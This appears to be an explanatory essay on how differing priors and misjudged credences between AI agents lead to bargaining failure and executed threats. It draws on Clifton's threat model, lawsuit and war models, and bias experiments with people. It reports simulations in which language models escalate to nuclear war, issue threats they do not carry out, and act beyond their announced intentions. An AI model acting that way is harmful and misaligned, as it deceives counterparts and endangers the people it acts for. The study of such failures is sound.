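# Disagreeing priors between AI agents: why different credences cause bargaining failure, and how to reduce the gap

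## Credences, priors and bargaining between agents

In bargaining, two or more parties try to agree on how to divide something or act together. The parties may be people, firms, states, or software agents that act for whoever deployed them. The terms a party will accept depend on what it expects to happen if talks fail. That expectation rests on probability estimates, such as how likely the party is to win in court, how likely the other side is to carry out a threat, and how long the other side can hold out. Probability theory describes how parties form these estimates, and game theory describes how they act on them. Parties whose estimates differ can fail to reach a deal that both would have preferred.

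### Credences and how evidence moves them

A credence is the probability that an agent assigns to a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core rules of the Bayesian account. First, an agent's credences must behave like probabilities, so they are never negative and sum to 1 over all the possibilities. Second, when the agent learns something, it sets its credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero and scales up the others by a common factor. The agent's credences before it takes a given body of evidence into account are its prior, and its credences afterwards are its posterior.

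The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. To update, as Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, explain, an agent multiplies its prior odds by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

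posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Suppose an agent wants to buy a machine and does not know whether the seller has a second offer. The seller refuses a low bid, which is three times as likely if the second offer exists. For an agent with a prior of 0.5, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a credence of 0.75. For an agent with a prior of 0.1, they rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a credence of 0.25. Both saw the same refusal and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but only the first now thinks the second offer probably exists.

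A hypothesis with a low prior can remain unlikely even after strong evidence for it. In a medical example from Orloff and Bloom, 0.5% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 99% of those who have it and 2% of those who do not. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50, but the patient still has only about a 20% chance of being ill.

The two rules do not determine which prior an agent starts with. Someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, will usually become more confident that the next one is black, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some coherent priors make the same observations lower that credence. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Game theorists similarly disagree about whether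 rational agents must share a prior.

### Three ways for agents to differ

Suppose agent A has a credence of 0.75 in the second offer and agent B has a credence of 0.25. They could have reached these credences in more than one way.

A and B may have started with the same prior, a credence of 0.5 that the seller has a second offer, and then seen different evidence. A saw the seller refuse a low bid, which is three times as likely if there is a second offer. B saw the seller cut the asking price, which is three times as likely if there is none. If they tell each other what they saw, and the two observations are independent given whether there is a second offer, the factors of 3 and 1/3 cancel and both return to 0.5.

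The agents may instead have started with different priors and seen the same evidence. Suppose A started at 0.5, B started at 0.1, and both saw the refusal. A's odds were nine times B's before the refusal and still are afterward. Neither has evidence about the seller that the other lacks, so sharing evidence won't narrow the gap. Someone who knows only their final credences can't tell this case from the previous one, in which sharing evidence would resolve the disagreement.

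An agent can also be mistaken about the other agent's credence, even when the two agree. A and B might both hold a credence of 0.75 about the seller while A believes that B's is 0.25. A will then predict B's behaviour wrongly, and much of what a negotiator does depends on such predictions. For example, an agent may commit itself to a threat because it overestimates how seriously the target will take it.

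### Games with private information

In game theory, a game specifies the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs, numbers that measure how much each player likes each outcome. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing its actions. A set of strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) if no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Negotiators seldom know each other's payoffs, because each has private information about its own costs, strength or commitments. Game theory long had no way to handle this, since what one player does depends on what it expects the other's payoffs to be, on what it thinks the other expects about its own, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by supposing that chance draws a type for each player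 before play begins. A player's type covers everything it privately knows, including what it believes about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the probabilities that governed the draw, known as the common prior. In Harsanyi's example of two competing firms, each firm knows its own costs and finances, and how much it has found out about its rival, and it uses the common prior to work out the probabilities of the rival's possible types.

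The modern definition separates the pieces. A Bayesian game, as Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, defines it, consists of the players, their actions, the unknown facts θ that affect payoffs, the possible types of each player, the payoff functions $u_i$, and for each type $t_i$ of player $i$ a belief $p_i(\cdot \mid t_i)$ about θ and the other players' types. A strategy $s_i$ assigns an action to each type. The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every player, every type and every alternative action $a_i$,

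$$E_{p_i(\cdot \mid t_i)}\big[u_i(\theta, s_i(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; E_{p_i(\cdot \mid t_i)}\big[u_i(\theta, a_i, s_{-i}(t_{-i}))\big]$$

where the subscript $-i$ stands for all the other players. In words, each type expects to do at least as well with its planned action as with any other, judged by that type's own beliefs and given what the other players' types will do.

The common prior is a further condition on the beliefs that this inequality does not include. It requires a single distribution $\pi$ such that $p_i(\cdot \mid t_i) = \pi(\cdot \mid t_i)$ for every type of every player. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Bayesian Games*, likewise give each player its own prior and treat sameness of priors as something Harsanyi added. The assumption still matters, because in equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others will actually do, and a player can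 hardly work out what another will do without knowing what that other believes. If the prior is common, a player who knows its own prior also knows everyone else's.

A dispute that Osborne and Rubinstein analyse shows how the outcome can depend on the prior. Agents A and B each choose to fight or yield. B knows whether it is strong or weak, but A does not. If both fight, A loses 1 and B gains 1 if B is strong, and A gains 1 and B loses 1 if B is weak. An agent that fights while the other yields gets 1, and an agent that yields gets 0. A strong B always fights. Suppose the common prior puts the chance that B is strong at 0.4. A then expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from fighting, which is more than the 0 it would get from yielding, so A fights and a weak B yields. At a common prior of 0.6, A yields and B fights whether it is strong or weak.

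Without a common prior, A's credence that B is strong might be 0.4 while B thinks it is 0.6. A fights. A weak B expects A to yield, so it fights too and loses 1, when it could have had 0 by yielding. Each agent plays an equilibrium strategy, but the two strategies belong to different equilibria.

### Bargaining failure

Bargaining fails, in the sense used here, when the parties could have made a deal that they all prefer to the outcome they got. Breaking off talks is not a failure if no deal would have suited them all.

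*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Jesse Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, adapts an example from the political scientist Robert Powell in which two countries dispute a territory. If the territory is worth 100 to each country, each would lose 10 by fighting, and the first has a 60% chance of winning, then war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the first and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. Both countries do better than war under any division that gives the first between 50 and 70, which is called the bargaining range. If the territory cannot be split, the countries can still run a war simulator that both trust and give the land to the simulated winner. Each country then has the same chance of winning as in a real war, but neither loses the 10.

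The example works because the countries agree on the 60%. If each rates its own chances higher than the other does, the range can shrink to nothing.

Bargaining can also fail because the parties cannot bind themselves to a settlement, and private information can cause failure even under a common prior. In the dispute above, with a common prior of 0.4, A still faces a strong B four times in ten and loses a fight it would have avoided had it known B's strength. Clifton cites a result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay for crises in which each side's strength is private. They assume that both sides know the costs of war, share a prior over strengths, and agree on how strengths translate into chances of winning. Even then, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough, because the settlement has to offer each side what its strongest possible type would expect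 to gain by fighting. Clifton also asks what happens if the sides do not share a prior, and how they could agree on one "without generating a regress of bargaining problems".

### What "prior" means for a neural network

The players in these models have explicit probabilities. Current AI agents run on neural networks, which consist of numerical weights adjusted during training, and no single weight stores the agent's credence that a counterpart is bluffing. Researchers still speak of a network's prior, but they use the term in several senses.

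A network's design biases it toward some functions before it sees any data. A network with more parameters than data can fit its training examples in endlessly many ways that give different outputs on other inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that the architecture, the optimizer, the scale of the initial weights and the stopping rule select among these fits, and that together they amount to a prior with "no single object to point at". According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the architecture contributes by making simple functions abundant among the possible weight settings. However, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that training may preserve, transform or erase the initial prior, so a developer cannot infer the finished network's biases from its design alone. Different architectures can also have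 similar priors. In the experiments in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025), using earlier training on related tasks to choose the initial weights reduced the differences between architectures and sometimes removed them, though every architecture failed badly on tasks far from that training.

"Prior" can also refer to what a network has absorbed from its training data. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights, and *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that they in effect infer which hidden source produced the text. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the network has learned to approximate the answers that Bayes' rule would give if new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. It does this without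 applying Bayes' rule to a stored prior.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested this on coin tosses. They trained one small network on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability, and another on coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Each network's forecasts closely followed those of a Bayesian with the matching prior. On coins of the 20% and 80% kind, the network with the narrower prior had 2.293 bits less prediction loss over 256 tosses than the network with the broad prior, and the difference for exact Bayesians was 2.290 bits. After ten heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives a chance of heads on the next toss of about 0.80 under the narrow prior and 0.92 under the broad one. This disagreement is strictly between priors, and it comes only from the choice of training data.

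The training distribution can be written down for coin flips but not for the messy text that large models are trained on, so researchers try to recover a large model's prior from its answers. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4, on questions such as how long men live. The method uses each prediction to build the next prompt and repeats this many times. A true Bayesian's answers would converge to its prior. Whether a language model's answers do so depends on how closely its in-context learning resembles Bayesian inference. Clifton cautions that advanced systems may run on a mix of heuristics that no model of a rational agent fits well. If so, saying that such a system has a credence of 0.3 means only that 0.3 is the number that best accounts for what it says and does.

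Two organisations that train agents separately, on different data and with different designs, have little reason to expect those agents to share the same priors, least of all about each other's private information. The principals, meaning the people or organisations that deploy the agents, therefore need a way to get them to use compatible priors about one another before a high-stakes encounter. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem. It is difficult because neither side can claim that its own prior is the correct one, and each may gain by misreporting what its agent believes.

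## How misjudging the other side's credence leads to an executed threat

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) illustrates the prior selection problem with a threat. One agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target, and threatens to seriously harm it if it refuses. An executed threat is the worst outcome for both agents, but it can still happen if the Threatener misjudges how seriously the Target will take the threat.

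### Why anyone would carry out a threat

Once the Target has refused, harming it leaves the Threatener worse off than doing nothing. A Target that sees this will ignore the threat, and a Threatener that expects to be ignored won't make one. Game theorists capture this reasoning with subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every later point in the game. Clifton's research agenda explains that rational agents in such an equilibrium never carry out a one-off threat of this kind.

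The agenda also describes how threats can become credible. An agent can build a record of doing what it said it would. It can bind itself in advance, so that backing down becomes impossible or carries a penalty. And some agents punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, which amounts to giving up money to carry out a threat. Clifton thinks that AI systems trained among other agents might pick up similar habits.

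In the post's threat game, a Threatener of the Commitment type can bind itself to carry out the threat if the Target refuses, while a Non-Commitment type can't and does nothing after a refusal. The Threatener knows its own type, but the Target does not.

### The condition for an executed threat

The model has two probabilities:

- $p_{Ta}$ is the Target's credence that the Threatener is a Commitment type.
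- $p_{Th}$ is the Threatener's estimate of $p_{Ta}$.

It also has four utilities, one for each agent if the Target gives in and one for each if the Threatener carries out the threat. The post leaves them as symbols, but a similar threat game in Clifton's agenda supplies numbers:

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The Target gives in | −5 | 5 |
| The Threatener carries out the threat | −10 | −2 |
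| No threat, or a bluff that the Target refuses | 0 | 0 |

A Target that refuses suffers the harm only if the Threatener is a Commitment type, so it expects $p_{Ta} V_{Ta}(\text{Carry out})$ from refusing. It gives in when giving in is better than that:

$$V_{Ta}(\text{Give in}) > p_{Ta}\, V_{Ta}(\text{Carry out})$$

Both utilities are negative, so dividing by the one on the right reverses the inequality. The Target gives in when its credence exceeds a threshold $p^*$:

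$$p_{Ta} > p^* = \frac{V_{Ta}(\text{Give in})}{V_{Ta}(\text{Carry out})}$$

The threshold is the loss from giving in divided by the loss from the harm. With the agenda's payoffs, it is 5/10, or 0.5.

A Commitment type wants to bind itself only if the Target will give in. It can't see $p_{Ta}$, so it applies the same test to its estimate and threatens when $p_{Th} > p^*$. The Threatener therefore makes a threat, meets a refusal and carries the threat out exactly when

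$$p_{Ta} < p^* < p_{Th}$$

Suppose the Target's credence is 0.3, but the Threatener estimates it at 0.7. The Target expects 0.3 × (−10) = −3 from refusing, which is better than the −5 from giving in, so it refuses. The Threatener expected it to give in, because at a credence of 0.7 refusing would have an expected payoff of −7. The Threatener has already bound itself, so it carries out the threat, leaving the Target with −10 and itself with −2. If the Threatener had known the Target's actual credence, it would not have made the threat, and both would have had 0.

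Misjudgment leads to an executed threat only when the Threatener's estimate of the Target's credence is above the threshold and the true credence is below it. If the Threatener estimates 0.3 when the truth is 0.7, it passes up a threat that would have worked. The size of the error matters less than whether it crosses the threshold. An estimate of 0.51 against a true credence of 0.49 leads to an executed threat, while an estimate of 0.45 against a true credence of 0.05 does no harm because both are below the threshold.

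### A Threatener that is unsure

In the post, the Threatener has a single estimate of the Target's credence, but a more careful agent would consider a range. Clifton raises this possibility but does not work it out, so the calculations below extend the model using the agenda's payoffs.

Let $q$ be the chance, in the Threatener's view, that the Target will give in. By committing, the Threatener expects

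$$5q - 2(1-q) = 7q - 2$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is above 2/7, or about 29%. Now imagine a Threatener that meets many Targets and knows, correctly, that 30% of them will give in. It does best by threatening them all. It then carries out seven threats in every ten and gains 0.1 per encounter on average, while the Targets lose an average of 8.5. No one here is irrational or even mistaken about the odds. The Threatener simply can't tell which Targets will pay.

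The 2/7 is the Threatener's loss from carrying out the threat, divided by the sum of that loss and its gain from success. If the Threatener lost 0.5 instead of 2 by carrying out the threat, it would need only a 1 in 11 chance of success. If it lost 20, it would need an 80% chance. In this model, the agents to worry about are those that can do a lot of harm while losing little themselves.

A Threatener may commit even when its best single guess is that the Target will refuse. Suppose it thinks the Target's credence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7. The midpoint is 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, so a Threatener that relied on that number alone would not commit. But there is a 40% chance that the credence is above 0.5, so the Threatener expects to gain 0.8 by committing, and it will carry out its threat 60% of the time.

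The Threatener could do better by demanding less, if the game allowed it, because a smaller demand lowers the Target's threshold for giving in. Suppose the Threatener gains whatever the Target gives up. With the same range of credences, its best demand is then 2.5 instead of 5, which raises its expected gain from 0.8 to 2.05 and cuts the chance of refusal from 60% to 10%. So part of the danger in the original game comes from the fixed, take-it-or-leave-it demand. The remaining 10% comes from the Threatener's uncertainty about the Target, which makes it worth taking a small risk of refusal to ask for a little more.

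Both agents could gain if the Threatener learned the Target's credence before committing. With a fixed demand of 5, the Threatener would threaten only the 40% of Targets that will pay, so its expected payoff would rise from 0.8 to 2 and no threat would be carried out. A Target with a credence of 0.3 would be glad to reveal it. But a Target with a credence of 0.6 would also want to claim 0.3, so the Threatener has little reason to believe the claim.

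### Disagreeing is different from misjudging

Clifton presents the game as an example of the risks of different priors, but strictly, the inequality compares the Target's credence with the Threatener's estimate of that credence. The Threatener knows its own type, so it always has better information than the Target about whether it is committed.

A natural way for the Threatener to estimate the Target's credence is to ask what it would itself believe in the Target's position. This estimate is correct if the two agents share a prior. But if the Threatener's prior is 0.7 and the Target's is 0.3, the Threatener estimates 0.7 and makes a threat that the Target will refuse.

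A Threatener that knew the Target's prior was 0.3 would not threaten, however wrong it thought that prior was. So different priors don't lead to an executed threat in this game if the Threatener knows about the difference. (They can still prevent agreement in disputes where it is uncertain how each side would do in a fight.) Different priors aren't necessary either, since the Threatener can misjudge the Target's prior even when the two priors are the same. If the Threatener knows what the Target will do, no threat is carried out, however wrong the Target is about the Threatener.

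Hypergame theory studies players who each see a different version of the game. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, distinguish first-level hypergames, in which no player realises that the versions differ, from second-level ones, in which at least one player knows that others may see the game differently and acts on its own picture of what they see. A Threatener that assumes the Target shares its prior is in a first-level hypergame. If it learns that the Target's prior differs, it moves to a second-level one, but it is safe only if its picture of that prior is accurate.

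The versions can differ in more than probabilities. Trencsenyi and colleagues give the example of a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that scissors is allowed. Similarly, a Target might not know that the Threatener can bind itself. The Target's credence in a Commitment type would then be zero, and updating by Bayes' rule can't raise a credence of zero, whatever the evidence.

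There is some evidence that language models misread their opponents in this way. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each action had a value on an escalation ladder that ended at 1,000, for all-out nuclear war. Forecasts fell at least 200 points short of the opponent's actual move 6% of the time for Claude, 8% for Gemini and 11% for GPT-5.2. Claude often went further than it had announced, which GPT-5.2 attributed to poor self-calibration. Payne interprets this mistake as projection, since GPT-5.2 itself valued consistency and did not consider that Claude might be exceeding its announcements on purpose. However, the models forecast only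 moves, so we can't tell whether they misjudged their opponents' credences, aims or something else.

### What the Target should infer from the threat

So far the Target has used the same credence before and after hearing the threat, but the threat is evidence about which type made it. If only Commitment types made threats, a Target that received one should conclude that it faces a Commitment type and give in, whatever its prior.

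That situation would not last if bluffing carries no penalty, because Non-Commitment types would see that threats work and start making them too. Suppose Commitment types always threaten and Non-Commitment types do so with probability $b$. A Target that receives a threat then multiplies its odds of facing a Commitment type by a Bayes factor of $1/b$.

A Target with a prior of 0.3 starts at odds of 3:7, so hearing the threat raises its credence to the threshold of 0.5 if $b$ is 3/7. If it thinks that fewer than about 43% of Non-Commitment types would bluff, it should give in. If it thinks that they all would, the threat gives it no evidence, so its credence stays at 0.3 and it should refuse. Clifton's inequality works as written when every type would make the same announcement. Otherwise, $p_{Ta}$ must be the Target's credence after hearing the threat.

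The agents can also misjudge each other's estimate of how often Non-Commitment types bluff. Suppose both start with a credence of 0.3 that the Threatener is a Commitment type, and both know this. The Target thinks that 90% of Non-Commitment types would bluff, so the threat raises its credence only to 0.32. The Threatener believes that the Target's estimate is 20%, so it expects the threat to raise the Target's credence to 0.68. The Threatener therefore commits, the Target refuses, and the threat is carried out even though both agents started with the same credence.

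Better evidence of commitment would help avoid this. If the Threatener can show that it has bound itself, the Target's credence goes to 1 and the Target pays. The Target then loses only the payment, but threats become profitable, and Clifton's agenda points out that agents have less reason to make a dangerous commitment if no one can see them make it. It also notes that AI systems lack the evolved signals, such as visible anger, by which people show that they mean what they say.

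Without such proof, the Target has to judge the threat by the Threatener's record, which can mislead. In the simulated crises, Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent backed down on the next turn after only 77 of them, or 27%. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them, so its opponents learned to discount them. That was reasonable until they played games with a deadline, in which GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive as time ran out. Gemini twice dismissed its nuclear warnings as bluffs, and both games ended in all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one game and a final warning in the other, but a random accident built into the simulation raised both to the maximum. Like Clifton's, these games have a Target that disbelieves the threat, but they do not show that the Threatener committed because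 it overestimated the Target's credence.

Language models may also draw poor inferences from an opponent's actions. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared three open-weight models' stated beliefs in games with hidden information, such as simplified poker, with the credences that Bayes' rule would give if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy. The gap was between 0.25 and 0.29 in total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the difference between the two probabilities. An error of 0.25 would be enough to lower a Target's credence from 0.7 to 0.45 and turn a payment into a refusal. In situations where the models' actions responded to the state of the game, Qwen's and Mistral's actions matched their stated beliefs more often than chance, but OLMo's did not, so its stated beliefs would have been little help in predicting its next move.

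### When a common prior prevents execution

Clifton states that the agents always avoid executed threats if they agree on a common prior probability that the Threatener is a Commitment type. This follows within the model because the threshold can't lie between $p_{Th}$ and $p_{Ta}$ if they are equal. How far the result extends depends on what else the agents know and how they behave.

They have to know that the prior is common, or the Threatener's estimate can still be wrong.

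The Threatener also has to know the Target's payoffs, since these set the threshold. Suppose both agents put the chance of a Commitment type at 0.6, but the Target would lose either 5 or 8 by giving in, with equal probability, and only the Target knows which. It would lose 6 on average by refusing, so it gives in if the loss from doing so is 5 and refuses if it is 8. The Threatener sees a 50% chance of success, well above 2/7, so it commits, and half the time it has to carry out the threat. This happens even though the agents share a prior over everything, including the Target's losses.

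The assumption that bluffing carries no penalty also matters. Suppose a Non-Commitment type loses 5 when the Target calls its bluff, perhaps because no one will believe it again, and the common prior is 0.3. In one equilibrium, Commitment types always threaten, Non-Commitment types bluff three times in seven, and the Target gives in half the time. Each threat is then equally likely to be real or a bluff, which leaves the Target indifferent between giving in and refusing. Non-Commitment types are indifferent between bluffing and staying quiet, and Commitment types expect to gain 1.5. The Threatener carries out a quarter of all threats, although both agents have the same prior and are right about each other's strategies. This example and the previous one extend Clifton's model by changing its assumptions, so they are not counterexamples to the claim as stated. But they suggest that a shared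 prior about commitment would prevent fewer executed threats in practice than in the model.

Agents who agree on the facts can still end up with an executed threat if they expect different equilibria. In the agenda's version of the game, the Threatener decides whether to commit at the same time as the Target decides whether to give in to threats, and both believe that any commitment would be real. In one equilibrium, the Threatener threatens and the Target gives in. In another, the Target would refuse and the Threatener makes no threat. Clifton notes that if each agent plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, the Threatener threatens and the Target refuses.

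Finally, the Target has to decide by comparing its credence with its threshold, which current language models don't reliably do. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of how models respond to threats, as part of work on surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards things the target's principal doesn't value. In preliminary experiments some models seemed inclined never to give in, and the researchers had to extend the prompt to get more varied behaviour. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones, for example when the threat was to spend money on something the target had no reason to mind. A Threatener that knew such a model's credence exactly could still predict its answer wrongly, and a change to the model's prompt could make earlier predictions useless.

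## How optimism on both sides prevents or delays agreement

Two parties can know exactly what each other believes and still have no deal that both would accept, because each thinks the other is wrong about what will happen if talks fail. This is mutual optimism, in which each party expects to do better without a deal than the other thinks it will. The Threatener in the threat game, by contrast, went wrong because it misjudged the Target's credence.

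### When the bargaining range is empty

The standard model is a lawsuit. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010), a review of the field, traces the model to work from the early 1970s. A plaintiff sues a defendant for an amount $J$, and the court will award either all of it or nothing. A trial costs the plaintiff $c_1$ and the defendant $c_2$. The plaintiff has credence $p_1$ that it will win, and the defendant has credence $p_2$ that the plaintiff will win. Both know these numbers, and both are risk-neutral.

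The plaintiff expects $p_1 J - c_1$ from a trial, so it will accept no less than that. The defendant expects to lose $p_2 J + c_2$, so it will pay no more. The bargaining range is empty if the plaintiff's minimum is above the defendant's maximum:

$$p_1 J - c_1 > p_2 J + c_2$$

Collecting the credences on one side gives the condition for no settlement:

$$p_1 - p_2 > \frac{c_1 + c_2}{J}$$

With a stake of 100 and costs of 10 each, the parties can settle unless their credences that the plaintiff will win differ by more than 0.2. Suppose the plaintiff's credence is 0.7 and the defendant's is 0.4. The plaintiff wants at least 60 and the defendant will pay at most 50, so they go to court. If the credences are 0.6 and 0.5, the plaintiff would accept as little as 50 and the defendant would pay up to 60, so they can settle for any sum in between.

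A gap between the two credences obstructs settlement only when each side is more optimistic about its own case than the other side is. If the plaintiff's credence were 0.4 and the defendant's 0.7, the plaintiff would accept as little as 30 and the defendant would pay up to 80. The gap matters more when trial costs are small relative to the stake. If the parties were fighting over 1,000 with the same costs, a gap of just over 0.02 would prevent a settlement.

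Whatever the verdict, the parties will wish they had settled. If the plaintiff wins, it ends up with 90 and the defendant loses 110, so both would have preferred a payment of 100. If the plaintiff loses, both are down 10 and would have preferred to drop the case. But they have to decide before they know the verdict, and at credences of 0.7 and 0.4 no fixed payment looks better than a trial to both of them. (Deals that depend on the verdict can do better, such as the high-low contracts that limit what each side can win or lose in court.)

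A court's rules can narrow the gap between what the two sides expect from a trial without changing their beliefs about the evidence. Yildiz describes work by Andreoni and Madoff that compares all-or-nothing awards with awards in proportion to the judge's confidence in the plaintiff's case. Suppose the claim is worth 100, a trial costs each side 10, and both parties think the judge will end up either 60% or 40% confident. The plaintiff gives the higher figure a 70% chance, and the defendant gives it a 40% chance. If the judge awards everything whenever confidence is above half, the plaintiff won't accept less than 60 and the defendant won't pay more than 50, so they can't settle. With proportional awards, the plaintiff expects to win 54 and the defendant expects to pay 48, before costs, so both would accept any settlement between 44 and 58. Risk aversion also helps, because it makes an uncertain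 verdict less attractive to both sides.

Optimism does not fully explain when people settle. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer, while in conventional arbitration the arbitrator can choose any terms. Yildiz reports that final-offer arbitration produces more settlements, although its all-or-nothing rule might seem likely to produce fewer. Farber and Bazerman concluded that optimism alone can't account for this difference. Final-offer arbitration is not exactly comparable to a court, though, because the parties choose the offers that the arbitrator picks from.

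### Self-serving predictions in experiments

In a series of experiments, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues tested whether people form such optimistic predictions even when both sides have the same evidence. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which 98 business students negotiated in pairs over a case where an injured motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and gave both the same 27 pages of testimony. The students knew that a judge had read the same material and decided on an award, but they did not know that it was $30,560. Before negotiating, each student predicted the award, with a reward for accuracy.

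The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, submitting sealed offers every five minutes. Each failed round cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never settled, the judge's award applied. The students' grades in a negotiation course depended on their results.

Ten of the 49 pairs failed to settle. On average, plaintiffs in those pairs predicted an award $41,800 higher than defendants did, compared with $6,562 higher in the pairs that settled.

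These failures probably didn't all begin with an empty range. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which a party that never settled paid $25,000 in fees. Going to the judge therefore cost a pair $50,000, so a pair whose predictions differed by $41,800 began with a range of $8,200. Fees from a failed round could not be recovered, so after one such round the pair could save only $40,000 by settling. That was less than the difference in their predictions, so no range was left. If such a pair failed to settle in the first round, something besides optimism about the judge must have prevented it, such as hard bargaining or different ideas of a fair settlement.

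The link between predictions and failure does not by itself show which causes which, since stubborn people might both predict favourable awards and refuse to settle. The main test in *Creating Convergence* was therefore to change the predictions. Before predicting the award, the students in 23 of the pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own case:

| | Ordinary negotiation (26 pairs) | After listing weaknesses (23 pairs) |
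|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

This is good evidence that the bias contributes to impasse, although listing weaknesses may also have made people more willing to compromise, because among the pairs that did so, a larger difference between the two sides' predictions no longer went with a slower settlement. Babcock and colleagues had earlier found that telling people about the bias had no effect. Participants expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune themselves.

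In another test, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), told some students which side they were on before they read the case and others only afterwards. Those who knew their side while reading settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect, though they still judged the replication a success. They concluded that settlements dropped because people who knew their side gave more weight to the legal arguments in its favour.

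Spamann (2024) found the same bias in predictions among students randomly assigned to argue one side of a case or to judge it. More than half of those arguing for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with less than a fifth of those arguing for the respondent. The judges fell in between. The difference was larger for students who got their roles 30 minutes before a ten-minute argument than for those who got them five days ahead, so the bias does not require long immersion in a case. Asking students to answer as a neutral observer made no detectable difference. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that strikes in simulated wage talks lasted longer when the two sides' views of a fair wage were more biased, and that background information about the dispute made the bias worse.

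All these subjects were people, and AI agents may not share the bias. A developer worried about it could have an agent predict the outcome before learning which side it represents, because this order led to more settlements in the 1995 experiment.

### Whether mutual optimism can cause war

Like a trial, a war is costly and has an uncertain outcome, so mutual optimism might also explain why countries fight. Political scientists disagree about whether it can explain wars between rational countries.

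Clifton's agenda starts from an article by James Fearon (1995), which gives three reasons why rational states might fight: they can't commit to a settlement, they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they can't divide what they are fighting over. Fearon didn't list disagreement about who would win as a separate reason, because he argued that rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so conflicting estimates must come from private information.

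In Alastair Smith and Allan Stam's model from *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), states begin with different priors about how battles will go. Each battle is evidence that both sides see, and they stop fighting when their credences are close enough for a settlement.

In 2007, Fey and Ramsay returned to the common prior and argued that rational states that share one will not go to war through mutual optimism, because a state's willingness to fight reveals what it knows. The earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, in which war costs each country 10, can illustrate this. In this version, each country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. Evenly matched countries have equal chances of winning, and a strong country beats a weak one 90% of the time. Both countries know these odds. A strong country doesn't know whether its opponent is strong, so it puts its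 own chance of winning at 70% and expects 60 from war. If both are strong, each expects 60, and no division of the territory can give both that much.

Suppose, however, that the countries will split the territory evenly unless both choose to fight. A weak country won't choose war, because it expects at most 20 from it. A strong country can work this out, so it knows that it will fight only if its opponent is strong too. Its chance of winning is then 50%, and war is worth 40 to it, less than its half of the territory, so it won't choose war either.

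The reasoning doesn't depend on these numbers. Under a common prior, the two countries' chances of winning must add up to 1 when averaged over all the cases in which they fight. Their combined payoff in those cases therefore averages 80, while a settlement always divides 100, so at least one country would do better, on average, to accept its share.

Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar (2011) objected that the result holds only if both sides must agree to a war, when a country can usually start one alone. In the example, a strong country that can attack without its opponent's consent will face an average opponent, not only a strong one, so it expects 60 and won't settle for 50.

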